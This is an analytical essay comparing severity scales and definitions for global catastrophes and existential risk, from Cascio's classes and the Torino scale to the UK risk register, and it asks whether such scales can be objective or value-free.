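- Class 5: The planet is sterile.
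- Class X: The planet itself is gone. Cascio's example is superhuman beings who take it apart to build computers.

In the text reposted in *eschatological taxonomy* (2007), Cascio also rated the chance of recovery as "excellent" for class 0, moderate for class 1 and slim for class 2. The examples of class 0 include a minor asteroid impact and a local nuclear war. If "moderate" means about 50 percent, then class 1 is half as bad as extinction for somebody who cares only about the long-term future. A 50 percent chance of recovery is far more pessimistic than Rodriguez's estimate of 97 percent or better.

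Class 0 of Cascio's scale stops at hundreds of millions of deaths and class 1 starts at several billion, so a pandemic that killed one billion people would belong to neither. The scale is more detailed above human extinction, where it separates disasters by what else they destroy. Someone who hopes another intelligent species might evolve after us has a reason to rank class 5 as worse than class 3, but someone who values only human lives does not.

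The Lifeboat Foundation's *Classifying Extinction Risks* compares Cascio's classes with Bostrom's 2002 classes, and argues that Bostrom's will never spread far beyond transhumanists because they depend on ideas about posthumanity. Cascio's first six classes avoid that problem, but they leave out the nonlethal disasters that worried Bostrom, such as permanent stagnation.

### Can the systems be restored?

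Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also grade disasters by their effects on the systems people depend on, including their own bodies, ecosystems, the food supply and political institutions. Simon Beard describes the approach in the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat*. Each system has a normal range in which it works as people expect. An extreme risk pushes at least one system out of that range. A catastrophic risk starts a cascade, until systems that encompass everyone in the world no longer work normally. In an existential catastrophe, restoring the systems is impossible or very hard, and people have to live in a much worse world.

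This grading can include a permanent dictatorship as well as a plague. However, "very hard" is a weaker requirement than "impossible". If survivors took a thousand years to rebuild industry, the collapse would seem to be existential under Beard's description, whereas Bostrom's grid has a separate category for a global dark age that ends.

Leaving the normal range isn't always bad. The industrial revolution permanently pushed nearly every economic system out of the range it had occupied for centuries. Beard's definition excludes such changes only because it also requires the new world to be "very inferior", at least by our present way of thinking.

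Beard developed this approach partly because he distrusted temperature thresholds. He had found papers that put the existential danger from climate change at 4, 5 and 6 °C of warming, with little research behind the numbers. Temperature measures the cause of the harm, but much of the harm depends on how people respond. He preferred to start with whatever could destabilise civilisation and then ask whether climate change could cause it.

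He pointed to work at the Stockholm Resilience Centre that sorts nine natural systems, such as the climate and the biosphere, by whether they are within normal bounds, show signs of leaving them or already pose a high risk. He knew of very little comparable work on social systems. Nobody can yet say, for example, how many governments would have to fail before the rest could no longer keep order.

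Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, count an event as a global catastrophe if it makes critical global systems fail, causes significant harm worldwide (such as a large and sudden fall in population), or is a sudden disaster that governments and companies together cannot control. Under the third criterion, classification depends partly on preparation. A virus that would have been uncontrollable in 1918 might not be a global catastrophe in a world that could make a vaccine in weeks.

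### From the Torino scale to six colours

Astronomers use the Torino scale to tell the public how worried to be about an asteroid. The planetary scientist Richard Binzel devised it in the 1990s. Its levels run from 0 to 10 and are grouped into five colours. The level depends on both the energy of the impact and its probability, so a large asteroid that will probably miss can get the same number as a smaller one that is more likely to hit.

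In early 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, reached level 3 on the Torino scale when its estimated chance of hitting the Earth rose above 1 percent. Within weeks, further observations brought it back to 0, although the damage it could do had not changed. Only levels 8 to 10 grade severity alone, because they apply when a collision is certain and differ in whether the destruction would be local, regional or global.

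In January 2018 the journal *Futures* published a similar scale by Turchin and Denkenberger, who wanted a single scale for all global catastrophes. Its six colours correspond to bands of probability for human extinction over the next hundred years, and to six levels of action that Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel had proposed.

| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Level of action |
|---|---|---|
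| White | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives and programmes |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax, and public investment |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, population control and major regulation |
| Purple | Imminent | An economy on an extreme war footing |

The middle bands each span a factor of 100, because nobody can estimate the probability of most of these risks more precisely. The red band spans only a factor of ten, to give better resolution where the danger is greatest.

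Turchin and Denkenberger then extend the scale to disasters of other sizes. A global catastrophe kills at least a billion people, or around 10 percent of the population. The next size up is a collapse of civilisation. The end of all life on Earth and the end of every civilisation in the visible universe rank above human extinction. They chose extinction as the reference point because they think lost potential can't be measured. They count humanity as surviving if it lives on in some technological form, such as emulations of human brains.

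Their ratings for nine risks all fit a rule that the paper doesn't state. The probability of the disaster times a weight for its size determines the colour, using the table above. For the two smaller sizes, the weights are their suggested chances of eventual extinction, 0.01 for a global catastrophe and 0.1 for a collapse. A weight of 10 for the end of all life on Earth fits the other two ratings that need a weight.

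| Risk | Size | Chance in 100 years | Weight | Weighted chance | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | End of all life | 1–10% | 10 | 10–100% | Red |
| Nanotechnology | End of all life | 0.1–1% | 10 | 1–10% | Orange |
| Synthetic biology | Extinction | 1–10% | 1 | 1–10% | Orange |
| Full-scale nuclear war | Collapse | 1–10% | 0.1 | 0.1–1% | Orange |
| Loss of a tenth of world food production | Global catastrophe | 10–100% | 0.01 | 0.1–1% | Orange |
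| Natural pandemic | Global catastrophe | 1–10% | 0.01 | 0.01–0.1% | Yellow |
| Global warming | Global catastrophe | 0.1–1% | 0.01 | 0.001–0.01% | Yellow |
| Supervolcano | Collapse | 0.01–0.1% | 0.1 | 0.001–0.01% | Yellow |
| Asteroid impact | Collapse | 0.001–0.01% | 0.1 | 0.0001–0.001% | Green |

The colour therefore measures something close to expected harm. Orange covers both a food shortfall that is more likely than not and could kill a tenth of humanity, and engineered pandemics with a few percent chance of killing everyone. A government would prepare for these very differently, so it would need to know the severity and the probability separately. Asteroids are green, but if astronomers found a large one on course for the Earth, Turchin and Denkenberger would make the risk purple, even though the impact would be no worse.

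AI is rated red only because the rule gives extra weight to the end of all life. A 1 to 10 percent risk of human extinction alone would be orange. A reader of the online announcement asked why its picture showed AI killing only humans, and was told that AI had ended up in the wrong column when the image was redrawn. Under the rule, AI would be orange in that column.

Turchin and Denkenberger also allow a risk's colour to be adjusted for factors other than size. A risk that people must act on within about five years may go up by one colour, and purple is for catastrophes that have started or could start at any moment, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis. They rate synthetic biology higher partly because it could become dangerous before nanotechnology or AI. They let experts move a risk up or down by agreement, but warn against raising urgent risks so far that people neglect the long term.

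Risks of unknown probability are harder to rate. For these, Turchin and Denkenberger's online announcement, *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, proposes choosing the colour by the level of prevention the risk requires. This makes the scale circular if the colour is then used to decide how much prevention to fund. The colour still records what experts recommend, but they have to reach that recommendation by other means. Taken literally, a red rating for AI would also mean recommending rationing and population control, which are poorly suited to a danger from software.

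They defend wide bands by arguing that prevention doesn't depend much on the exact probability, and that the right response to an asteroid would be nearly the same at 5 percent as at 25. Yet their own scale would rate an asteroid that threatened extinction orange at 5 percent and red at 25. Wide bands also hide progress, because cutting a risk of extinction from 9 percent to 0.2 percent would leave it orange, while cutting one from 11 percent to 9 would change its colour.

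Another reader questioned the yellow rating for global warming, because some harmful warming seems very likely this century. The reply was that the gradual toll of 2 to 6 °C of warming could be very large, but that a global catastrophe should be more like a single event, since otherwise cancer would count too. The rating therefore covers the roughly 1 percent chance that warming and the conflicts it causes kill a billion people, and excludes most of the expected damage from climate change.

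They rate the total risk from all causes red. They expect some global catastrophe in the next hundred years, and cite cheaper weapons, divided governments and dangers nobody has yet thought of. Under the rule, even a global catastrophe that was sure to happen would rate only orange, because its weighted chance would be 1 percent. The red rating for total risk therefore depends on the larger disasters, above all AI.

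### Definitions in American law

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. The Act, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Neither definition includes a death toll or dollar figure. Bostrom and Ord would count a permanent world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but under the Act it could be at most a global catastrophe.

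Congress also defined "global catastrophic and existential threats", with a lower threshold. The definition includes anything that may cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, which American law defines as systems vital to the United States. A threat that could disable the country's power grid would therefore qualify even if it did little harm elsewhere.

The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on these risks within a year and every ten years after that. The reports must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. Separating the two avoids the main weakness of the colours, since readers can see whether a risk is serious because it is likely or because its consequences would be terrible.

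RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the assessment under the Act, covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It describes the worst consequences of each and, where possible, its likelihood, but doesn't put the six on a common severity scale. Its summary chart compares the geographical extent of the consequences with the quality of the evidence, so a pandemic that killed a million people and one that killed a billion could appear in the same place.

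Asteroids are the only hazard they divide into clear grades. An object about 30 metres across can devastate a city and arrives about once a century. One of 300 metres can devastate a country and arrives about every 100,000 years. One of 3,000 metres can cause global devastation and arrives about every 10 million years. Because size and frequency are given separately, the classes can be compared by the average energy they deliver per year. At the same density and speed, each object carries about a thousand times the energy of the one before, so the largest class delivers roughly ten times as much per year as either of the others.

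Estimates for the other hazards are much less precise. Willis and colleagues report that forecasts of nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80 percent, and call the likelihood of a catastrophe involving AI deeply uncertain. They put the annual chance of a supereruption at about 1 in 15,000, or about 0.7 percent per century, roughly seven times the figure that Turchin and Denkenberger used. The color bands are wide enough that raising the supervolcano's probability by that factor would still leave it yellow, as their designers intended.

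### The British register's top level

The British government's National Risk Register rates emergencies on five levels of impact and five of likelihood. Deaths are one of several kinds of harm that contribute to the impact level. The lowest impact level covers 1 to 8 deaths, and the next three end at 40, 200 and 1,000. Above 1,000 deaths, the impact is "catastrophic", the highest level.

Each of the lower bands covers about a fivefold range. The top band starts at about a thousand deaths and extends to the death of all 69 million people in the country. The register's worst-case pandemic, in which about 840,000 people die, therefore has the same score for deaths as an accident that kills 1,100. Halving the pandemic's death toll would save 420,000 lives without changing the score.

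The missing levels can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one emergency would kill 1,500 people and has a 10 percent chance of happening, while another would kill 840,000 and has a 3 percent chance. Both get the highest impact level for deaths, but the register puts a 10 percent chance one likelihood level above a 3 percent chance. The first emergency therefore looks worse on the grid, even though its expected death toll is 150 and the second's is 25,200.

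If the register continued in fivefold steps, the pandemic would be at level 9, the death of the whole British population at level 11, and the death of everyone on Earth at level 14. Fourteen levels would be awkward to print on a grid, but tenfold steps above 1,000 deaths, starting at level 5, would reach the world population of 8.2 billion at level 11.

There is a reasonable case for stopping at 1,000. The register helps officials, emergency services and businesses prepare, and above some point an emergency needs the whole government's attention whatever its exact size. But the open top level becomes a problem when people use the grid to decide how much to spend on different dangers. The grid also leaves out deaths abroad, because the register covers harm to the United Kingdom.

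### AI rules

AI law and company policy use "catastrophic" or similar words for much smaller events. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage, and amendments in 2026 brought the law closer to California's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If all the victims died, these thresholds would fall at levels 2, 3 and 4 respectively on the Calgary fatality scale. A disaster would have to kill more than 16 million times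 as many people as California's minimum to reach the lower of Kemp and colleagues' two thresholds. California's figures equate a death or serious injury with about 20 million dollars of damage, New York's original figures with 10 million and OpenAI's with something like 100 million. Bostrom and Cirkovic's figures imply 1 million dollars per death. The legal and company thresholds make sense for rules about what a company must assess or report, but they are far too low to identify disasters that threaten humanity.

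### The scales side by side

| Scale | What it grades | Levels | Where the cuts fall | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calgary fatality scale | Deaths | 10 | Powers of ten, from 1 to 1 billion | Inside the top level |
| Kemp and colleagues | Share of humanity killed, with disruption of global systems | 3 | 10%, 25%, everyone | A separate term |
| Cascio | Deaths, and the survival of civilisation and other life | 7 | Hundreds of millions, billions, everyone, most life, all life, the planet | The fourth level |
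| Cambridge systems grading | Whether vital systems work and can recover | 3 | One system fails, failures spread worldwide, recovery is impossible or very hard | One form of the top level |
| Torino | Impact energy and probability | 11 | Diagonal lines on a chart of the two | No level of its own |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Size and probability | 6 | Mostly factors of 100 in probability | The reference point for the colours |
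| US Act | Harm to civilisation | 2 | No numbers | The whole of the top level |
| UK register | Several harms, including deaths in the UK | 5 | 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 deaths | Inside the top level |

These scales rate the COVID-19 pandemic very differently. The World Health Organization estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is level 8 of 10 on the Calgary scale, but only 0.2 percent of humanity, a fiftieth of Kemp and colleagues' lower threshold. The pandemic is too small to count as a global catastrophe on Turchin and Denkenberger's scale. By deaths it belongs in Cascio's class 0, although it destroyed no regional civilisation. The Cambridge grading could class it as catastrophic, because it disrupted hospitals, schools, travel and trade across much of the world at once. Jehn and colleagues describe it as one of the events closest to a global catastrophe in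 recent history.

A bloodless but permanent world dictatorship gives nearly the opposite result. It would score zero on the Calgary scale, fit none of Cascio's classes and meet none of Kemp and colleagues' thresholds. Turchin and Denkenberger put futures of endless suffering beyond extinction on their version of Bostrom's grid, but do not assign them a colour. Only the Cambridge grading could place the dictatorship at its highest level, and only if life under the regime were judged to be much worse.

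## Can a severity scale be objective?

People who publish severity scales often call them objective without explaining what they mean. *The Yew Disaster Severity Index* (2019), for example, presents a scale, similar to those for earthquakes, meant to measure humanitarian needs "holistically and objectively". The word has at least three meanings. A scale could be value-free, so that nobody's view of what is good or bad affects the ratings. It could be repeatable, so that different people give the same disaster the same rating. Or it could be natural, so that its levels begin and end where something in the world changes abruptly.

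A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is repeatable, because any two police officers with working radar will agree about who broke it. It isn't natural, because nothing special happens to a car at 50. It isn't value-free either, because whoever set it had to weigh pedestrians' lives against drivers' time.

### Two logarithms

A death count is the obvious starting point for a value-free scale. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson graded wars and smaller conflicts by the logarithm of the number killed. His data, which an American archive distributes as *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels, 1809-1949*, cover 779 pairs of opponents, with magnitudes from 2.5 (about 300 deaths) to 7.5 (about 30 million). Keller and Wilson's *An Evaluation of Chemically Related Disasters Using the Bradford Disaster Scale* applies a logarithmic scale of fatalities to industrial accidents.

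Survivors can also be the basis of a logarithmic scale. If T is the population before the disaster, D the number of deaths and L the number left alive, the two scores are

death score = log₁₀(D)

survivor score = log₁₀(T/L)

Suppose the world population has grown to 8.3 billion.

| Deaths | Survivors | Death score | Survivor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8.29 billion | 7 | 0.0005 |
| 10% of humanity | 7.47 billion | 8.92 | 0.05 |
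| 50% | 4.15 billion | 9.62 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 83 million | 9.915 | 2 |
| All but 5,000 people | 5,000 | 9.919 | 6.2 |
| Everyone | 0 | 9.919 | Infinite |

On the death scale, going from a 99 percent loss of the population to extinction adds only 0.004 to the score. The survivor scale puts extinction infinitely far above everything else, but a disaster that kills 10 million people scores close to zero on it.

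Both scales use only counts of people and put the six disasters in the same order, but they space them differently. The spacing matters when people group the scores into levels or ask how much worse one disaster is than another, though not when they only want a ranking. The choice of scale therefore determines whether there is a wide gap between extinction and the other disasters, and we can't make that choice by counting the dead.

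Someone who agrees with Parfit has a reason to prefer the survivor scale. A person who cares only about the people killed would do better with the plain number of deaths than with either scale, because even on the death scale, going from one death to ten raises the score as much as going from 100 million to a billion.

The economist Robin Hanson connects the two scales in a model of how many people a disaster of a given strength would kill. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, assumes that some people can withstand much more than others, so that killing the last few takes a far stronger disaster. If S is the strength,

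1/D = 1/S + 1/T

Rearranging this gives S = D × T/L, so the logarithm of the strength is the death score plus the survivor score. For small disasters, the sum is almost the same as the death score. The sum is 11.9 if 99 percent of people die and 16.1 if 5,000 people survive, and it has no upper limit.

Hanson also considers a model in which everyone is about equally vulnerable. The number of deaths is then the smaller of S and T. (The paper's formula uses the larger, evidently by mistake.) Using figures for war deaths, he estimates the yearly chance of a war that kills everyone at roughly 1 in 1,000 if people are equally vulnerable, and less than 1 in 3 million if their vulnerability varies. How hard it is to get from 99 percent dead to extinction is therefore partly a question of fact. But S measures a disaster's strength, and harm doesn't increase in proportion to strength. An asteroid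 with ten times the energy needed to kill everyone would do humans no more harm than one with just enough.

Statisticians sometimes use a similar transformation for purely technical reasons. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, apply one to epidemic death tolls. No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, and the transformation removes that limit so that they can use standard methods for studying extreme events. They don't claim that the last deaths are infinitely bad.

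### What goes into a death toll

A logarithmic severity score depends on someone's judgment about which deaths belong to the disaster. Improbable Research's *Thinginess fails* (2016) quotes the science writer Brian Hayes on the trouble Richardson had with this. Historians may disagree about who fought in a war, when it began and ended and how many people it killed, and many wars merge or split. A conflict that killed 10 million people scores 7 if it is counted as one war, but if it is counted as two wars with 5 million deaths each, each war scores 6.7.

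Designers must also choose between counting absolute deaths and counting deaths as a share of the population. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), which covers 565 armed conflicts over two thousand years, scales deaths to today's world population in some of its charts. A war that killed 10 million people when the world population was 500 million killed 2 percent of humanity. The same share today would be 166 million deaths, which raises the war's death score from 7 to 8.2. Using shares makes sense if the aim is to measure the danger to humanity as a whole. But it means each death counts for less when the world has a larger population, which is hard to accept if the aim is to measure the harm to the people who died.

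The time window can matter just as much. Suppose a slow famine kills 1 percent of the remaining population each year for 20 years. It kills about 5 percent within five years, too few to count as a catastrophe in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but 18 percent over the whole period. Longer windows also include more deaths that would have happened anyway. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so 300 million deaths in five years, or 3.6 percent of humanity, would be normal. A scale needs to count only the deaths above that level, and someone has to estimate what the level would have been without the catastrophe.

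Indirect deaths are even harder to score objectively. In Hanson's main example, only one in fifty survivors of the initial disaster also survives the social collapse that follows. If 50 million people survived the disaster, one million would survive the collapse. Counting the later deaths raises the survivor score from 2.2 to 3.9 but adds less than 0.003 to the death score. Leaving them out would ignore the stage that brings humanity closest to extinction. But including them requires a judgement about causes, because some of those people might have died in a later war that the collapse only made more likely.

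### Would two people give the same rating?

Engineers have studied related problems in risk matrices, grids that combine a probability rating with a severity rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes 24 such problems, including ambiguity. In an international standard for car safety, for example, a dangerous situation belongs in one class if most drivers meet it a few times a year, and in the next class if the average driver meets it at least once a month. A situation that arises eight times a year fits neither description well. The choice can matter because moving a borderline case down from the highest safety rating can halve the effort of developing the product.

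Raters can also interpret the wording of disaster scales differently. Those using the Cambridge grading must decide whether vital systems would be "very hard" to restore, and an economist and an engineer might judge the same ruined power grid differently. Krisper adds that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale and may change their answers from one day to the next. Designers sometimes add an even more extreme level so that raters are more willing to use the one below it.

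Numerical cut-offs reduce the ambiguity, but a small error near a cut-off can change the rating. With 8.3 billion people, a cut-off of 10 percent gives 829 million deaths and 831 million deaths different ratings, although no estimate of such a disaster would be that precise. The mathematician Anthony Cox, whose work Krisper summarises, proposed that a small change should never move a hazard straight from the lowest rating to the highest, which requires at least three levels. The existential threshold used alone has only two, so every borderline case breaks Cox's rule.

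Krisper explains why raters might disagree but doesn't measure how often they do. To find out, researchers could ask several people to rate the same disasters separately, and then correct for the agreement they would get by luck. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose a scale has two levels and each of two raters puts 90 percent of disasters in the lower one. They would agree 82 percent of the time if they assigned ratings at random in those proportions. If they actually agree 85 percent of the time, kappa is only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly all real disasters are small, so raters could agree almost every time without showing whether they agree on the levels that matter most here. A proper test would need imaginary disasters described in enough detail to rate.

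Raters' scores can also agree because the scale is too coarse to reveal their differences. Suppose one rater thinks a war would kill 98 percent of people and another thinks it would kill 99.8 percent. Their death scores are nearly identical, at 9.910 and 9.918, but their survivor scores are 1.7 and 2.7 because the first rater expects ten times as many survivors. The survivor scale is less repeatable in this case, but it reveals an important disagreement.

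### Looking for natural breaks

If disasters came in distinct sizes, with few in between, people could put the cut-offs in the gaps. Richardson found no such gaps in wars. He argued that their severity follows a power law, and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds with modern data and methods that he was largely right. Under a power law, the chance that an event's severity exceeds *s* is

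P(S > s) = ks^(−α)

The α in this formula is unrelated to the threshold in Greaves's definition. Hanson cites an estimate of α = 0.41 for war deaths. At that value, 39 percent of wars that kill at least a thousand people kill at least ten thousand, and 39 percent of those that kill at least a million kill at least ten million. The proportion is the same at every starting size, so no death toll marks the beginning of a new kind of war. For terrorist attacks, the estimate is 1.4, so only 4 percent of attacks above any given size are at least ten times that size, but this proportion is also constant.

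*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) proposes a truncated log-normal curve instead of a power law for the 72 epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's data. The choice of curve could greatly affect how often we should expect the worst epidemics, but neither curve has a gap where a cut-off would naturally go.

These curves describe how often disasters of each size happen, but there could still be breaks in what happens afterwards. Extinction is the clearest case, because it rules out the recovery that even one surviving community might manage. There may be another break where a population becomes too small to last. Hanson assumes that a hundred people living close together would be enough, since groups of about seventy seem to have colonised both Polynesia and the Americas. He adds that it might take many thousands if the survivors were scattered and couldn't reach one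 another. The forecasting tournament set its threshold at 5,000. A hundred survivors would score 7.9 on the survivor scale and 5,000 would score 6.2, so even people who agree that there is a break can disagree widely about where it is.

A sharp line can also be unimportant. *Homo sapiens* would cross one by evolving into another species, but nobody need be worse off.

### Adding up different kinds of harm

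So far the scale has counted only deaths. A wider scale might also include lost institutions, suffering among survivors and ecological damage, but no single natural unit measures all of these. Suppose a panel gives a pandemic and a war the following scores out of 10.

| Disaster | Deaths | Lost institutions | Suffering | Ecological damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| War | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

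If all four kinds of harm have equal weight, the pandemic scores 4.25 and the war scores 5.5. If deaths have 60 percent of the weight and the rest is split equally among the other three, the pandemic scores 6 and the war about 5.3. The pandemic ranks as worse once the weight on deaths passes 47 percent, so two panels that agree on the effects of both disasters could still disagree about which is worse.

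Even agreed weights may not make a severity scale objective, because the scores are often only ranks. Krisper points out that an ordinal scale gives only an order, so adding or multiplying its numbers has no defined meaning. Which disaster ranks as worse can depend on the operation people choose. A disaster that scores 8 for deaths and 3 for lost institutions is worse than one that scores 5 for both if we add the scores (11 to 10), but less bad if we multiply them (24 to 25). The steps may also differ in size. If one scale is linear and another logarithmic, one extra point might mean a little more damage on the first and ten times as many deaths on the second.

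Putting ordinal ratings in a grid doesn't avoid these problems. Krisper takes an example from Cox in which two fuel leaks are rated with an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both could get the highest rating for frequency, but an ounce counts as negligible damage, so the first leak gets a medium rating and the second a high one. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

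Cox also found that a grid can do worse than random guessing when the most severe hazards are the least likely, which is common among disasters. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a hazard is rated low if both are under a half and medium if only one is over a half. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, and its expected harm (probability times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is rated medium, but its expected harm is only 0.065. Among hazards whose probability and severity add up to 0.75, every hazard rated low has a higher expected harm than every hazard rated medium.

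Another approach is to convert every harm into a single unit. Stefánsson discusses a definition by the decision theorist Ralph Keeney that compares risks with the same expected number of deaths. The risk with more deaths and a lower probability is more catastrophic, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Stefánsson notes that "deaths" could stand for the loss of any good, such as insect species or hectares of forest. To include the damage that deaths do to society, the unit might have to be as broad as total welfare. But measuring total welfare requires deciding how much each kind of harm contributes to it, so this approach needs weights too.

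People can avoid weights by accepting a partial ranking, in which one disaster is worse than another only if it is at least as bad in every respect and worse in at least one. Bostrom's grid works this way. A larger war that scored 9, 9, 7 and 6 would rank above both disasters in the table, but neither the pandemic nor the first war would rank above the other.

The drawback is that this method can leave most pairs unranked. If scores are independent and never tie, half of all pairs can be ranked when there are two kinds of harm, but only one in eight when there are four. Real harms tend to occur together, so the actual shares would be higher. Agreeing on a range of weights would also help. If everyone gives deaths between 50 and 80 percent of the weight and divides the rest equally, they can all agree that the pandemic is worse than the first war without agreeing on an exact weight.

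Partial rankings still require a judgement about which harms to include. Leaving out animals, for example, gives them a weight of zero.

### Above extinction

Many severity scales have extinction at the top, usually because no disaster can kill more people. But some outcomes could be worse than extinction, such as a permanent regime that keeps billions of people in torment. If that regime killed nobody, it would score zero on the survivor scale and have no death score, because zero has no logarithm. The survivor scale also couldn't place anything above extinction, because extinction has an infinite score.

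Greaves leaves room for such outcomes by defining existential catastrophes as events about as bad as extinction "or worse". One could turn her comparison into a severity score by dividing the expected value that an event destroys by the amount that extinction would destroy:

severity = (EV − EV(C))/(EV − EV(X))

An event that changes nothing scores 0 and extinction scores 1. If the future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a regime worse than extinction −50, the regime scores 1.5. Somebody who agreed about the regime but thought the future was worth only 10 would score the regime at 6. The scale has no top, which is an advantage, but its numbers depend on how good people expect the future to be.

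The order near extinction is also open to dispute. Someone who prioritizes preventing suffering may prefer extinction to the regime, while someone who thinks human survival matters for its own sake may not. Making extinction the highest level settles this disagreement without argument.

Scales that run out of levels can become confusing. Krisper gives the example of the European Union's energy labels, which ran from A for the most efficient appliances to G for the least. As appliances improved, officials added A+, A++ and A+++, then planned to rearrange the scale to run from A to G again. A disaster scale could avoid this by leaving the numbers above extinction open.

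### Can a definition leave out value terms?

Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts. Among the definitions of existential catastrophe that she considers, only those based on premature extinction clearly qualify. (One could replace "premature", which may sound like a judgement, with a date.) Definitions based on lost value don't qualify, nor do those based on lost potential under the more plausible meanings of "potential".

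Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a descriptive definition might have advantages. It could make existential risk easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage value terms, and it would work differently when people disagree about values. Greaves isn't convinced by either. She thinks scientists can study particular events, such as a permanent dictatorship based on AI, in mostly neutral terms, and use the evaluative concept to explain why they chose those events.

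Suppose two people disagree about whether a permanent end to technological progress would be terrible. With an evaluative definition, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about whether this stagnation counts as one. A descriptive definition that includes stagnation settles that question, but leaves them disagreeing about whether this existential catastrophe is terrible. Greaves doesn't think either kind of disagreement is clearly better for discussion.

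A definition limited to extinction leaves out several of the disasters Greaves cares about, including a war that leaves a small population permanently at subsistence. One could describe each of these in neutral words and add it to the definition, but the list would still reflect its writer's beliefs about which events matter and which are likely. Greaves accepts that a narrower definition can help focus attention on realistic cases, but it is more complicated and applies less widely. It would also miss a new danger until somebody added it.

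A list of levels can also depend on a value judgement. Cascio's classes are largely descriptive, because people could check whether a disaster had killed everyone or sterilised the planet, but their order depends on whether the loss of other species matters.

### Keeping the study of risk apart from ethics

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the usual definitions of existential risk are too ambiguous for other researchers to repeat an assessment. The definitions don't specify how much potential must be lost, or how likely the loss must be to last, so whether a disaster qualifies depends on whether the person judging it shares the original researcher's assumptions.

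Cremer and Kemp want to divide the subject into four fields. Extinction ethics would cover whether human extinction is good or bad, and existential ethics would cover which forms of society are better than others. The study of catastrophic risk would cover the causes and probability of global catastrophes, and the study of extinction risk would cover those of extinction. They think the last two are suited to scientific methods and can proceed without answers from the first two.

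Cremer and Kemp see a similar problem in Ord's proposal that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and then take time for a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. People can't tell what threatens their potential unless they already have some idea of what it is. Cremer and Kemp allow that people could begin with dangers like nuclear winter, which almost nobody wants, but they expect much less agreement about which futures are worth protecting.

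Greaves's suggestion that scientists study selected events in neutral terms is close to what they propose, and it doesn't require giving up the evaluative concept, which helps identify disasters that kill nobody. A team that studied only extinction and mass death would have no reason to look at a bloodless world dictatorship unless someone working on ethics told them it mattered.

Analysis of global catastrophes can't be fully separated from ethics. Researchers have to decide whether to measure deaths, hunger or the loss of governments, and those choices depend on what they think is bad. Cremer and Kemp concede that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, and propose separating it from ethics only where possible. They also say that checking whether a preventive measure is proportionate will require some debate about existential ethics. Their example is constant mass surveillance,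 which Bostrom discusses as a defence against catastrophe. Some people might accept it and others would find it appalling, and a death toll can't settle how much freedom a government should give up in return for a lower risk.

Stating the threshold α in Greaves's definition would meet only part of Cremer and Kemp's complaint about ambiguity, because people would still have to say which future they value. Cremer and Kemp see some merit in Bostrom's open commitment to technological progress, because readers who reject it know what they are rejecting. The 2024 version of *Democratising Risk* asks researchers to openly acknowledge their moral and empirical assumptions and to make the field's judgements more democratic.

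### What designers need to publish

A usable scale needs enough documentation for an outsider to repeat a rating and identify any points they dispute. The following example shows what the documentation for a simple scale of deaths might include.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Variable | Deaths above the normal number, direct and indirect, as a share of the world population when the disaster began |
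| Cut-offs | 1, 10, 50, 90 and 99 percent, then fewer than 5,000 survivors, then none |
| Time window | Ten years from the start of the disaster |
| Value judgements | All deaths count equally at any age, while future people, animals and harm to survivors count for nothing |

Many people would reject the last row, and publishing it lets them do so before they use the ratings. Designers who want to include other harms should publish the score for each harm as well as the total, so that readers can apply their own weights. They should also report which weights change the ranking. In the example above, the pandemic ranks above the war only if deaths have more than 47 percent of the weight.

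Before governments rely on the scale, several people should separately rate the same set of disasters, including imaginary ones near the top. The designers should publish the level of agreement for each step of the scale, since a high average could come entirely from agreement about small disasters. They should also explain the reason for each cut-off. The 5,000-survivor cut-off is based on a rough guess about how many people a population needs to survive, while the 10 percent cut-off is just a round number.
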